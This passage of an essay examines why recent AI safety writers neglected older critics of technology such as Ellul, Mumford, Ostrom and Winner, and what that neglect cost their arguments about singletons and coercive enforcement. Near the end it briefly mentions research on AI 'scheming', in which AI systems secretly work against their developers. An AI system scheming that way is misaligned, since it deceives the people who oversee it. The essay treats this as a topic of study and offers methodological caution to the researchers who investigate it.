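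The most dramatic explanation is that Kaczynski made Ellul embarrassing to cite. I know of no writer on AI who has given this as a reason, though people might not admit it. Bostrom cited Kurzweil's book and Joy's essay even though both reprint a long passage from the manifesto. The explanation also can't account for the absence of Mumford, whom Kaczynski hadn't read when he wrote the manifesto, or of Ostrom, who had no connection to Kaczynski.

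Counting how often writers in other fields cite Ellul could test these guesses. If economists who write about automation cite him just as rarely, his absence from AI safety writing needs no special explanation. If his citations in several fields fell sharply after 1995, the theory about Kaczynski would be much more plausible.

### What the neglect cost

Neglecting the older critics didn't weaken the recent writers' main argument. Mumford saw that automation frees rulers from disobedient people, but Kulveit and colleagues explain much more fully than he did why institutions serve the people they depend on. Ellul and Mumford also offered no workable plan for rival countries.

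The omission of Ostrom mattered more. In 2002 Bostrom thought that a singleton might be the only escape from ruinous competition, and in 2014 Alexander proposed his Gardener, which is much the same thing. Ostrom had already published cases of lasting cooperation without a single ruler in 1990, and she shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for this work. Her cases involved small villages whose rules took a long time to develop, so they wouldn't have refuted either writer. But both could have checked whether her conditions for cooperation applied before they concluded that only one all-powerful agent could solve the problem.

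Bostrom's advice on enforcement has a similar gap. He argued that if a country refused to regulate a technology that could destroy the biosphere, other countries should use force against it as a last resort, even before it had attacked anyone. This goes further than Hardin's mutually agreed coercion. The small first penalties Ostrom described wouldn't be enough if a single violation could kill everyone, as Bostrom feared. But having countries help write the rules, another of her conditions, might make them less likely to refuse regulation.

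The recent writers also had to face old objections. Jedlička complains that Kulveit's scenario treats the public as onlookers, and sociologists had been making the same complaint about theories of autonomous technology for forty years. Winner replied to the sociologists in 1991, and his reply would have been useful to the recent writers in 2025.

AI researchers have recently found an old literature useful. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly work against their developers, with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes. In both cases, a small group of committed researchers risked seeing what it expected to see. The comparison gives people who study scheming a specific mistake to avoid, and identifying that mistake mostly required knowing the history of the ape research.

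Kulveit and colleagues' list of future work includes a similar historical analysis of how past technological transitions affected the links between the economy, culture and the state. Winner's account of the Skolt Sámi and their snowmobiles would be a good place to start.
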